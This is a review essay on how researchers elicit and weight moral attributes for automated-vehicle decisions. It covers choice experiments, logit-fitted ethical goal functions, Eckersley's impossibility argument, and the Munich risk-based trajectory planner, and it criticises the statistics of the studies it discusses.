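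It is also hard to say what caused any of the differences. As Gros and colleagues acknowledge, the animations added movement, colour, depth, background detail and a second viewpoint together. The groups also differed in who was in them. In the drawings group, 51 people mainly travelled by bicycle and 15 had a master's degree, compared with 38 and 32 in the animation group. Testing ten attributes in two kinds of scenario also meant 20 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance even if the format had no effect. The drop in car preservation is too large to dismiss as chance, but the rise in moral responsibility is less certain, with a p-value just under 0.02.

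The number of people who thought the list was complete rose from 52 of 103 with the drawings to 65 of 101 with the animations. Gros and colleagues describe the second figure as "approximately one-third", but it is nearly two-thirds. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.045). They take it as a sign of better understanding. They may be right, but a vivid animation could also keep people's attention on what it shows and make them less inclined to ask what is missing.

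The prediction was also very easy to satisfy, since either more new attributes or less confusion with animation would have confirmed it. Eight people in each group, about 8 per cent, proposed a relevant new attribute. According to the paper's abstract, a larger proportion did so with animation, but this is true only among those who called the list incomplete.

### The same hundred people, almost certainly

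The group that saw the drawings looks very much like the 100 volunteers from the rating study plus three more people. The rating study had 46 women, 50 men and four others, and the drawings group had 47 women, 52 men and four others. Both included 73 people aged 18 to 24. The rating study's volunteers split 51–49 on whether the list was complete, and the drawings group split 52–51.

The ratings match even more closely. For nine attributes with two scores each, none of the 18 scores differs by more than 0.04 between the papers. This leaves out physical harm, which the two papers seem to average differently. Given how much individual ratings varied, two separate groups of about 100 people would typically differ by 0.1 to 0.2 on each score.

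Gros and colleagues don't say that they reused the earlier data. Reusing data is fine, but readers should know about it, because the two papers could otherwise look like independent evidence for the same ratings. If the samples overlap as they seem to, the second paper doesn't replicate the first, and the two studies together involved about 204 people instead of 304. Nearly all of them were young and most were students. Gros and colleagues say that their samples are unrepresentative and that they were testing a method, so these scores shouldn't be used in a vehicle.

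They avoided virtual reality because putting people in the driver's seat might lead them to judge as participants rather than impartial observers. This concern is reasonable, but researchers who only ask for judgements don't learn what people would do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, discusses the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can push a man off a bridge to save several others. Most people said that pushing him would be wrong, but in a simulation most of them acted to save the larger number. Anyone eliciting values for vehicles therefore has to decide whether to rely on what people say or what they do under pressure. Considered judgements seem the better guide for a rule that legislators can debate in advance.

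### Asking experts an open question

Before showing their 18 experts the cyclist on the narrow road, Suryana and colleagues asked them what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects mattered, without giving them a list to choose from. They then sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons.

Some categories, such as safety, legality, fairness and efficiency, overlap with the attributes in the rating study. Others, such as courtesy, passenger comfort, adapting to local customs and making the vehicle's intentions clear, have no clear equivalent there. One expert said that a vehicle mustn't appear threatening. Another noted that a vehicle can signal to a pedestrian that it is safe to cross by slowing down. A few categories, such as giving a driver enough warning before handing back control, are closer to engineering requirements than to moral attributes.

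The 13 categories don't include fair innings, social status or a pedestrian's responsibility for the danger, probably because the experts were mostly thinking about everyday driving, where nobody has to choose a victim. People think about blame and the value of lives when they consider crashes, and about comfort and courtesy when they consider ordinary manoeuvres, so a list that comes from only one kind of scenario will have gaps.

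When discussing the cyclist, the experts who expected the vehicle to stay behind her mostly cited the law and safety. Those in favour of passing gave a wider range of reasons, including traffic flow, comfort and emissions. Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said explicitly that the vehicle *should* stay behind. Across the interviews, the experts put safety first. They also considered legality, but often put safety or practical concerns ahead of it when they conflicted. The students also rated physical harm above legality in non-critical scenarios.

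The interviews are better for collecting reasons than for ranking them. Suryana and colleagues inferred the reasons' priority from how the experts combined them, and sometimes had to infer the reasons too. When discussing the cyclist, they mainly asked what would happen next rather than what should happen. Several experts also assumed that the passenger could take the wheel and overtake, which removes the vehicle's dilemma. The experts came from the researchers' professional networks and from referrals, and 12 of the 18 were academics. People who cycle to work on that road may have different views on how close a vehicle should pass.

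### Searching for conflicts first

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose using a computer to find the situations worth asking about. They treat values as goals and define a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value.

In this method, developers start with rough, cautious assumptions about what people value. They then build a simple model of how the vehicle and other road users interact, giving each one goals, beliefs and possible actions. Next, a program searches the model for situations in which values might conflict. The developers show these situations to the people affected, perhaps as simulations. Finally, they revise the model based on the responses and repeat the search.

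Rakow and colleagues illustrate this with cyclists who feel intimidated when vehicles pass too closely. The developers first model a vehicle designed to give little weight to a cyclist's comfort. The search finds passes that are legal but unpleasant, and the developers show these to cyclists, varying the lighting and road surface. A cyclist might then say that the problem is the noise or the spray from a wet road, which a questionnaire about "psychological harm" could easily miss.

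This example illustrates a proposal and doesn't report sessions with real cyclists. The search can find only conflicts that the model can represent. If the model doesn't include rain, the program won't generate a wet road, and the developers will learn about spray only if a cyclist mentions it. Rakow and colleagues therefore want vehicles to keep records after deployment so that people can report bad behaviour and developers can look for the conflict behind it. This depends on the vehicle having recorded the right things, and the researchers acknowledge that some conflicts will be impossible to reconstruct.

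### Judging a parent at a traffic light

*NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes seven everyday driving scenarios that a group at North Carolina State University created in virtual reality. In one, a parent trying to get a child to school on time approaches a traffic light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either brakes or drives through, and either arrives safely or causes an accident, which gives eight versions. Each participant sees one version of each scenario and, instead of naming or rating attributes, rates how moral the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

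The three factors, character, action and outcome, come from the Agent-Deed-Consequences model. To estimate how much the action matters, researchers can take the average rating of the four versions in which the parent brakes and subtract the average of the four in which the parent drives through. Both sets contain the same combinations of character and outcome, so those factors cancel out. Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether an accident lowers a caring parent's rating as much as an abusive parent's.

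This design has an advantage over relevance ratings. Each participant sees only one version, so she can't easily tell which features the researchers are varying. She also doesn't have to know which attributes influence her, and an attribute's effect can show up in the averages even if people are reluctant to admit it.

Pflanzer and colleagues used the same eight-way design with two written scenarios. The latest paper, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), presented such low-stakes situations to both ethicists and lay people, using written stories, video clips and immersive simulations.

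The researchers pick the factors in advance, a weakness that Gros and colleagues also found in the Moral Machine. Participants who think the child's fear matters most cannot say so in a single rating. The scenarios also concern human drivers. A participant who thinks worse of an abusive parent for running a light has told researchers little about how an empty robotaxi should approach the same light, because the robotaxi has no driver whose character participants could judge.

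## Weighing the attributes in an ethical goal function

A list of moral attributes can't tell a vehicle what to do when the legal path would injure someone badly and the illegal path would injure her slightly. For that, the vehicle needs both attributes on one scale. Gros and colleagues give the simplest form of an ethical goal function as:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, such as the one that would follow if the vehicle braked in its lane. Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, for example how badly someone is injured. The function uᵢ turns that level into a score, which lets death count for far more than twice as much as a broken leg. The weight wᵢ sets how much attribute i counts relative to the others, and Σᵢ adds up the weighted scores. The vehicle calculates U for each available action and takes the one with the highest total.

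Since relevance ratings can't supply the weights, Gros and colleagues asked people to choose between actions and worked backwards from the choices.

### From choices to weights

They used a multinomial logit model, which turns utilities into predicted choices:

P(a) = exp(U_a) / Σ_b exp(U_b)

P(a) is the share of people expected to choose option a, and the sum in the denominator covers every option. With two options, the predicted split depends only on the difference between their utilities. It is 50–50 for a difference of 0, 73–27 for a difference of 1, and 95–5 for a difference of 3.

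Fitting runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose 100 people choose between two actions that are identical except that one is illegal, and 73 choose the legal one. Illegality then has a weight of about −1, since ln(73/27) ≈ 1. Real tasks vary several attributes at once, so a program searches for the set of weights that maximises:

ℓ(w) = Σₙ log P(cₙ)

Here cₙ is the option a person picked in the n-th recorded choice. Apart from the sign, this expression has the same form as the loss used to train GAIA-1. Like GAIA-1, an ethical goal function of this kind is learned from human behaviour, but it has a couple of dozen named weights rather than billions of unnamed ones.

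### Eighty-nine people and thirty tasks

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students aged 18 to 24. Two failed the attention checks, and the remaining 87 made 24 choices each, or 2,088 in all.

Each task showed a table with two possible actions by the vehicle, described by six attributes with four levels each:

- physical harm, from none to death
- psychological harm, from no distress to lasting trauma
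- moral responsibility, from fully responsible (running into the road without looking) to a victim of external factors (pushed)
- fair innings, from someone over 80 to a child
- legality, from following every rule to running a red light
- environmental harm, from minimal to large-scale destruction

The paper defines legality by the individual's conduct, but these levels describe the vehicle's infractions, so the weights measure those infractions. The levels don't include how many people get hurt, so the function can't distinguish one death from five, even though saving more lives is among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine.

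Participants could also pick a third option, which the paper describes both as the vehicle taking no action and as "no choice". They picked it only 3.4 per cent of the time. Gros and colleagues infer that people felt obliged to choose, especially when lives were at stake. But the third option came with no description of who would get hurt, and that alone is enough reason to avoid it.

Design software generated 30 tasks, and each participant saw 24 of them at random. In the 12 critical tasks, both actions led to severe injury or death. In the 18 non-critical tasks, both led to minor injury or none. Gros and colleagues fitted separate weights for each kind of task and combined them with a rule. If only one action falls in the lower-harm group, the vehicle takes it. If both fall in the same group, the vehicle compares their utilities using that group's weights.

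### How good 63.8 per cent is

Gros and colleagues tested the models with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the choices into five parts, fitted the weights on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted each part. The average accuracy was 63.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points and a worst result of 57.5 per cent.

Guessing would score 50 per cent rather than a third, because the test left out the "no choice" answers and the models only had to pick one of the two actions. The models therefore predict better than chance, but how much better is harder to judge because it depends on how the researchers divided the choices into folds, which the paper doesn't state. The folds contained 417 or 418 choices. Neither number is a multiple of 24, so at least a few participants had their answers split between folds. If the researchers shuffled all the choices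 first, nearly every test choice came from someone whose other answers had helped to fit the weights, and the test is weak evidence of how well the models predict new people's choices. If they divided the list participant by participant, most test choices came from people whose answers hadn't been used to fit the weights. Either way, the same 30 tasks would recur in every fold, so the test would be weak evidence of how well the models predict choices in new dilemmas.

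When the tasks repeat, a table of the most popular answer to each one is a more demanding baseline. Gros and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.29. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, a rough calculation from that figure gives the most popular answer an average share of between 65 and 79 per cent. The table would then have matched or beaten the fitted models. It would be useless in a vehicle because it has no answers for situations outside the original 30, but its accuracy suggests that participants agreed about things the weighted sum doesn't capture.

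The paper also reports a "strong model fit", with rho-squared values of 0.43 and 0.46. Rho-squared measures how much better a model fits the data than a null model does, and the published values match a null model in which all three options are equally likely. Much of the apparent fit therefore comes from the fact that hardly anyone picks "no choice". Against a null model that already accounts for this, the values fall to roughly 0.23 and 0.28.

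### A cyclist and a pedestrian

Suppose a cyclist of 30 rides into the road without looking. The vehicle can stay in its lane and kill her, or legally move into the next lane and severely injure a pedestrian of 30 on a crosswalk. The published weights for critical tasks give:

| Attribute | Stay: level | Weight | Swerve: level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Death | −0.70 | Severe injury | +0.45 |
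| Psychological harm | Severe trauma | −1.54 | Severe trauma | −1.54 |
| Moral responsibility | Fully responsible | 0.00 | No responsibility | −1.89 |
| Fair innings | Aged 20–49 | −1.77 | Aged 20–49 | −1.77 |
| Legality | Fully legal | 0.00 | Fully legal | 0.00 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0.00 | Minimal | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **−4.01** | | **−4.75** |

(The positive weight for severe injury doesn't mean that people like injuries. Every critical option had either this level or death, so only the gap of 1.15 between them matters.)

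The predicted share who want the vehicle to stay is:

exp(−4.01) / (exp(−4.01) + exp(−4.75)) = 0.68

This leaves out the model's two constants for an option's position in the questionnaire, which has no equivalent on the road, and its constant for "no choice". Without them, the model predicts that about two-thirds of people would rather kill the careless cyclist than disable the blameless pedestrian.

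Now suppose the cyclist was only distracted, and so partially responsible. That level has a weight of −1.40, which lowers the total for staying to −5.41. The predicted share for staying drops to 34 per cent and the vehicle swerves, so whether she lives depends on which of two adjacent responsibility levels describes her inattention.

The original result is also fragile. The two actions would tie if the weight for "no responsibility" were −1.15 instead of −1.89, a difference of only two standard errors.

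The weights also produce results that are hard to believe. For example, a vehicle might have to choose between killing one person legally and severely injuring another, of the same age and responsibility, by running a red light. The totals for physical harm and legality are −0.70 for the killing and 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42 for the injury, so the model predicts that 67 per cent would prefer the legal killing. Yet every participant said afterwards that physical harm should always count, while 21 per cent said that legality should never count.

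The design may explain this. The critical model has to estimate 14 differences between levels from only 12 tasks. However many people answer a task, their choices between its two actions show only how those two compare overall. Twelve such comparisons aren't enough to determine 14 unknowns, so the fit depends on the few occasions when somebody chose neither action. This would also help to explain why the weights penalise a minor infraction more than a moderate one, and harm to a 30-year-old more than harm to a child.

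Many of the estimated weights are highly correlated. Gros and colleagues read some of these correlations as signs that participants link the attributes in their moral thinking, though they concede that one could be an artefact of the design. Most of them are probably artefacts, because estimates become correlated when the tasks don't vary two levels separately. To reduce the correlations, the researchers simplified each model to about 14 parameters before cross-validation. The 63.8 per cent is therefore a result for the simplified models and isn't evidence for the weights in the table.

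### Trade-offs the tasks never posed

No task in the main experiment asked people to choose between a severe injury and a minor one. Gros and colleagues left out this comparison because they expected people to avoid the severe injury every time, which would have taught them nothing about the other attributes. The design is sensible for studying legality or age, but it could not test the rule that puts the lower harm group first, which is based on a pilot study with ten people.

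The missing comparison matters most when outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are on a road. Suppose one path will certainly break a passenger's finger and another has a one in 10,000 chance of disabling a cyclist. Goodall's function would multiply each severity by its probability, which requires knowing how many broken fingers are as bad as one disabling injury. This experiment can't provide that number or show how serious an infraction people would accept to turn a severe injury into a minor one.

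The comparisons of psychological harm have a similar gap. Pilot participants found it odd to pair a fatal crash with little distress, so in critical tasks the researchers allowed only moderate distress or severe trauma. No participant therefore compared a severe injury that left the victim calm with one that left her traumatised. In the fatal options, the trauma must also be that of someone other than the person killed, and participants may have pictured different people.

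Some participants said they would rather an adult over 80 die than a child have PTSD for life. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule, because an option that left the child with PTSD but no physical injury would fall in the lower harm group, and the vehicle would always choose it.

All of these choices are also hypothetical. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) instead estimates drivers' utilities from what they do on the road. This avoids asking anyone to imagine a crash, but an observed manoeuvre shows only which option the driver chose, not how she ranked the others. Using these utilities would also bring drivers' bad habits back into the goal function.

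### Whether the attributes simply add up

Several participants said responsibility mattered less to them when the person was a child. A function that only adds fixed weights can't reflect that. For example, suppose a child has run into the road without looking, a blameless adult of 30 is on a crosswalk, and both face the same injury. In the published weights, age and responsibility add up to −1.30 for hitting the child and −1.77 − 1.89 = −3.66 for hitting the adult. The model predicts that 91 per cent of people would have the vehicle hit the child.

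The usual repair is an interaction term:

U = … + w_RC · R · C

R is 1 if the person is fully responsible, C is 1 if the person is a child, and each is 0 otherwise. With w_RC set to −1.89, having caused the danger would not make harm to a child count for less. The vehicle would still hit the child because of the odd age weights. Gros and colleagues list interactions as future work. Six attributes with four levels each have 135 pairwise interactions, so 30 tasks could not test them all, and someone would have to decide which to test.

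### One set of weights for people who disagree

An alpha of 0.29 is well below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reasonably reply that people hold different values, so disagreement needn't mean bad data. The disagreement is still a problem for a function that gives everyone the same weights.

Suppose half of a population gives a weight of −3 to harming a child instead of an adult, and the other half gives it 0. In a task where nothing else differs, 95 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second will protect the child, or about 73 per cent overall. A single logit model fitted to these choices gives a weight of −1, which matches neither group nor their average of −1.5.

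Gros and colleagues suggest models that estimate how weights vary between people, or that sort people into groups with separate goal functions. A vehicle would still need one decision, and Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose reaching it by a vote. They learned a model of preferences from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, and their system aggregates those preferences when it faces a dilemma. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) separates this approach into two steps. A summary model approximates all the voters' preferences over every possible option, and a voting rule then picks among the available options.

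Voting and adding up utilities can give opposite answers. If 60 people prefer braking by 0.5 units each and 40 prefer swerving by 3 units each, braking wins the vote, but swerving wins on total utility, by 120 to 30. Adding makes sense only if one person's unit means the same as another's, and people's choices can't establish that. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also argues that people may prefer an option for reasons unrelated to how much good it does, so the utilities that researchers infer from preferences are at best a rough guide to utility in the ethical sense.

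### Weights that shift with the stakes

Gros and colleagues conclude that weights change between critical and non-critical situations. Some of their comparisons are misleading, because they compare single weights when only the differences within an attribute have a meaning. These are the differences:

| Change | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
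| Fully responsible to not responsible | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Over 80 to child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Fully legal to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Minimal to high environmental harm | −0.60 | −0.66 |

The paper reports that people penalised environmental harm more sharply in non-critical tasks, but the last row shows almost no difference. Responsibility and age count about four times as much in critical tasks. If people answered more erratically in one kind of task, all its logit weights would shrink by the same factor, but these rows change by very different factors. The 12 critical tasks give poor estimates of the weights, so the pattern could still be partly noise.

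Responsibility and age are reasons to care more or less about somebody's injury, so one would expect them to matter more when the injury is worse. If they do, two functions aren't required, because a single function that multiplied them by the severity of the injury would behave this way at every level of harm.

Using separate functions for critical and non-critical situations creates an abrupt boundary. Suppose the vehicle can either obey the law and hit a blameless pedestrian, or speed up illegally (a moderate infraction) and hit a fully responsible cyclist, with the same injury either way. Under the critical weights, hitting the cyclist scores better (−1.24, against −1.89 for the pedestrian). Under the non-critical weights, hitting the pedestrian scores better (−0.70, against −0.88 for the cyclist). Breaking the law only when the injury would be severe is a defensible policy, but a vehicle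 whose forecast hovered between "minor" and "severe" could switch between the two options several times a second. Gros and colleagues recognise that there will be grey zones and that braking may turn a critical situation into a non-critical one partway through.

### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

More tasks and better statistics would fix many of these problems, but they wouldn't answer Eckersley's (2019) objection in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that high-stakes systems shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense, because no such function can satisfy all of our strong moral intuitions.

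His proof comes from population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes. One version is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In an illustration with invented numbers, the first group is ten people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.

1. Raise the ten to 101 and add a million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This makes things no worse, since everyone's life is worth living and the original ten have gained.
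2. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone is at level 2. If the added group was large enough, this is no worse, because it removes a great inequality.
3. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better, since everyone gains.
4. But the original ten excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including those at level 3.

The final population is therefore better than the original, and the original is at least as good as the final one. A utility function gives each population a number, and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so the function must violate at least one of the four principles. The same is true of a function learned from human feedback, as long as it still ranks every population.

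Eckersley instead proposes building in uncertainty, so that a system could treat some pairs of options as incomparable or assign only a probability that one is better than another. Some uncertainty is unavoidable even then, because every complete ranking breaks at least one link in a circle of n principles. The probabilities of breaking each link therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent for four principles. Under one of his decision rules, the system takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks a human.

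The theorems Eckersley presents in detail are about welfare, and they don't apply directly to a vehicle, which doesn't choose between a small happy population and a vast miserable one. But he expects similar conflicts among almost any competing goals, such as fairness and freedom. He says that dilemmas about whom to hit have had too much attention, and that a more fruitful question for self-driving cars is how to trade time saved against accident risk.

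His advice about uncertainty is still useful on ordinary roads. A vehicle behind the cyclist on the narrow road could wait or ask a remote operator if it found no clearly best action, but it couldn't ask anyone half a second before a crash. In either case, the 68 per cent from the worked dilemma is the wrong number to use in Eckersley's rule, because it is the predicted share of people who would choose an action, not the probability that the action is right.

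### The reply from augmented utilitarianism

Aliman and Kester agree with Eckersley that utility functions defined only over outcomes are a safety risk. But they argue that his theorems do not affect their framework, because it scores the whole event as a particular person judges it at a particular time.

In Aliman and Kester's example, most people today would prefer a population of ten billion very happy people to a vastly larger one with lives barely worth living. But a society that already consists of the larger population might find the move to ten billion repugnant, because most of its members would have to die out or be killed. The ranking depends on the starting population and how the change would happen, so there is no single order of outcomes to which the theorem could apply.

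This answers the theorem as stated, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A vehicle must fix the starting situation s and the judge x when it decides. Uₓ(s, a, s′) then gives one number to each available action and its result, and those numbers form a complete ranking. If the judge's principles together rank exactly these options in a circle, the function will violate one of them. Aliman and Kester could reply that real people, judging from one standpoint, rarely hold such principles. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that would need to be checked.

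They also propose revising goal functions regularly, a process they call a socio-technological feedback loop. They suggest letting people experience simulated outcomes in virtual reality before each revision, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel about something they have only imagined.

Gros and colleagues divide the loop into four connected ones. The governance loop keeps the vehicle's rules within legal and moral limits, and the design loop turns people's preferences into rules. The development loop builds and verifies the system. The operation loop manages the system in use and feeds lessons from that use back to the other three. They next plan to show people simulated decisions by the current function and the attributes that determined each one. If people keep objecting, the researchers might add an interaction or a new attribute.

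This should catch results like the vehicle that hits a child for running after a ball, since few people would watch that and approve. It is less suited to conflicts like Eckersley's. A panel could approve each of the first three steps in the population example as a small improvement on the last version, then reject the result when someone compared it with the first version. Revisions to a vehicle's weights could cycle in the same way, with each revision fixing the complaint about the previous one. To notice this, the people running the loop would need to test every new version against all the earlier cases, not just the ones that prompted the change.

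## How explicit attributes work with learned perception and planning

A goal function can assign weights to harm and responsibility, but other components must estimate the harm on each path and determine who caused the danger. In the hybrid design that Gros and colleagues propose, neural networks do much of this. The main technical objection to their remedy is that it returns part of the moral judgement to the networks, which were supposed to be unfit for it.

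### A choice that turns on a probability

Suppose a vehicle has two manoeuvres left. One puts an expected harm of 0.30 on a pedestrian, and the other puts 0.25 on a cyclist. The goal function takes 0.10 off the pedestrian's figure if she caused the danger, which perception believes with probability p. The vehicle compares:

Pedestrian: 0.30 − 0.10p

Cyclist: 0.25

The two figures are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.45 the pedestrian's figure is 0.255, so the vehicle endangers the cyclist, but at p = 0.55 it falls to 0.245 and the vehicle endangers the pedestrian instead. The weights are the same in both cases, and a slightly different camera image could account for the change.

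The function's two totals differ by only 0.005 on either side of the flip, yet the flip raises the pedestrian's expected harm from zero to 0.30. The choice is even more sensitive to the harm estimates than to p. If the vehicle estimated her expected harm at 0.31, the break-even point would move from 0.5 to 0.6.

If a network tended to overestimate p for people in districts with few crosswalks, those people would repeatedly bear the extra risk, whereas random errors would fall on different people each time. Children bear a similar repeated risk when detectors miss them more often than adults.

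A lot depends on how the vehicle determines p, because a camera cannot record whether someone "caused the danger". Developers could train a network on video clips labelled by people, but the network's weights would then encode the labellers' views about blame in a form nobody can read. Alternatively, they could write a rule that derives responsibility from simpler facts, such as the pedestrian's position and the colour of the light. Perception could still get those facts wrong, but people could read the moral judgement in the rule.

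An explicit layer can also include a rule for handling uncertainty. A legislature could forbid any discount unless p is at least 0.95, much as courts presume innocence. The vehicle would then treat the pedestrian as blameless at both 0.45 and 0.55. Its treatment would still change abruptly at 0.95, but people would no longer lose protection because of little more than a guess. An end-to-end network has no obvious place for such a rule.

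### A planner with five principles

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which shows what explicit ethical terms look like in working software. At each time step, it generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user:

R = q · H

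Here q is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. A neural network supplies the forecasts behind q, predicting each road user's position as a spread around the most likely path. H comes from a statistical model fitted to American crash records, and depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · v_rel

The masses of the two parties are m_A and m_B, and v_rel is their relative speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, her velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

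The model separates protected road users, such as drivers, from unprotected ones, such as cyclists, but deliberately ignores age and gender. This leaves the perception system fewer attributes to misclassify, but it also means that a frail 85-year-old woman and a 25-year-old athlete get the same estimate.

The planner then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as another path stays within it. In the paper's illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists is too risky, so the vehicle stays behind them. Among the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no path meets the limits, only risk counts. The risk cost is:

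J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises unequal treatment.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
- J_R is a discount for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

These terms can favour different paths. Suppose one path carries a one in 1,000 chance of doing 0.9 units of harm to someone, and another a one in ten chance of doing 0.2 units. The risks are 0.0009 and 0.02, so J_B favours the first path, while J_M favours the second. Harm is usually a far bigger number than risk, because risk is harm multiplied by a small probability. The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their tests therefore don't give the terms equal influence. Much depends on the exponent γ, which few members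 of the public would recognise as a moral choice.

The planner assigns responsibility with a written rule. It calculates a "reachable set" for each road user, which is everywhere that person could physically and legally be at each moment. If a pedestrian could reach the point of a possible collision only by breaking a traffic rule, the planner discounts her risk. No network has to judge blame, but perception still has to locate her accurately, since half a metre can separate a legal crossing from an illegal one. The rule is also crude. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone running for his life, and they leave open how large the discount for each violation should be.

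The printed formulas appear to contain a mistake. J_B divides by the number of road users, but J_R does not. With three road users, a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5 adds a third of her risk to the cost through J_B and subtracts half of her risk through J_R. Unless the other terms prevented it, putting her in more danger would lower the total cost. According to the paper, the design rules this out, so the mistake may be only in the printed formulas. But anyone who reads the formulas can find it, which is an advantage over an end-to-end network with the same defect in its weights.

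Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. When they compared the 100 highest risks for each group, the risk to other road users was much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The vehicle's own risk was similar under both.

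That comparison uses the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and in them the total harm to road users other than the vehicle itself was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The paper attributes this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The tests also left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users couldn't react to the vehicle. The risk estimates covered errors in prediction but not in detection. So the 2,000 scenarios don't show how the planner would handle the pedestrian and the cyclist when p is uncertain.

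When the journal version came out in February 2023, TUM (2023) said that the algorithm had been validated only in simulation and that road tests with the research vehicle EDGAR would follow.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's point of view. If the vehicle comes through a slower car's blind spot and cuts in front of it, it may correctly calculate that the gap is safe but still dangerously surprise the other driver. Their own planner includes an estimate of how well others can anticipate what the vehicle will do. At a simulated merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they set the other drivers' uncertainty low, and slowed to take a larger gap further back when they set it higher. This refinement seems sensible, but perception must supply the extra estimate, and they say models for producing it are at an early stage.

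Making a formula readable also does not explain why anyone should accept it. According to a summary in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised the Munich planner's designers for not making clear how they chose its principles or resolved conflicts between them. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), Franziska Poszler, who helped to design the planner, continues this work by proposing a decision model for hazardous situations and listing value-laden terms that engineers still need to define technically.

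### Planning by the reasons of the people involved

Both frameworks that Suryana and colleagues published in 2025 aim at meaningful human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018. *Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including those it affects. *Tracing* requires that someone who understands the system can be held responsible for what it does.

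The two frameworks are meant to make tracking measurable. Both use the case that Suryana and colleagues had put to experts in interviews, in which a vehicle can overtake a slow cyclist only by entering the opposite lane. They score the vehicle's behaviour from 0 to 1 for a policymaker who wants it to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and doesn't want a car following her closely.

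Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use the scores as an alarm. If any score drops below 0.7, the vehicle has to plan again, and the planner may then treat the opposite lane as less strictly forbidden. The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 for the first ten seconds of close following and then falls:

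R_driver = exp(−0.2 · (t − 10))

Here t is the time in seconds that the vehicle has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. In the simulation, an ordinary controller stayed behind her, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after about 11.5 seconds. The vehicle briefly used the opposite lane and arrived after 18 seconds.

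The result depends heavily on the assumption that drivers tolerate ten seconds. If they tolerated 30, the driver's score wouldn't reach 0.7 until almost 32 seconds, when the trip was nearly over, though the cyclist's score might have triggered replanning first. Suryana and colleagues discuss how the choice of threshold could delay replanning or make it too frequent, but they don't test other values.

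The policymaker's score is lenient. It is exp(−0.2d), where d is how many metres the vehicle has strayed past the centre line. On lanes 3.5 metres wide, a vehicle in the middle of the opposite lane still scores just over 0.7, which is too high to set off the alarm. A police officer might give any crossing of a solid line a zero. Although the constant 0.2 looks like a technical detail, choosing it settles this disagreement over how severely to score a crossing.

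The other framework compares whole trajectories. For each one, it averages every person's score over time, multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up:

S(T) = B(w) · Σᵢ wᵢ Sᵢ(T)

Sᵢ(T) is person i's average score for trajectory T, and wᵢ is that person's weight. B(w) is a "balance" factor that shrinks as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero.

The vehicle could pass the cyclist, who was riding at 5 km/h, with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind her. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. A heavy weight on the driver also favoured the small gap, while a heavy weight on the cyclist favoured the large one and a heavy weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Near the boundaries between these ranges of weights, a slight change in the weights switched the choice abruptly.

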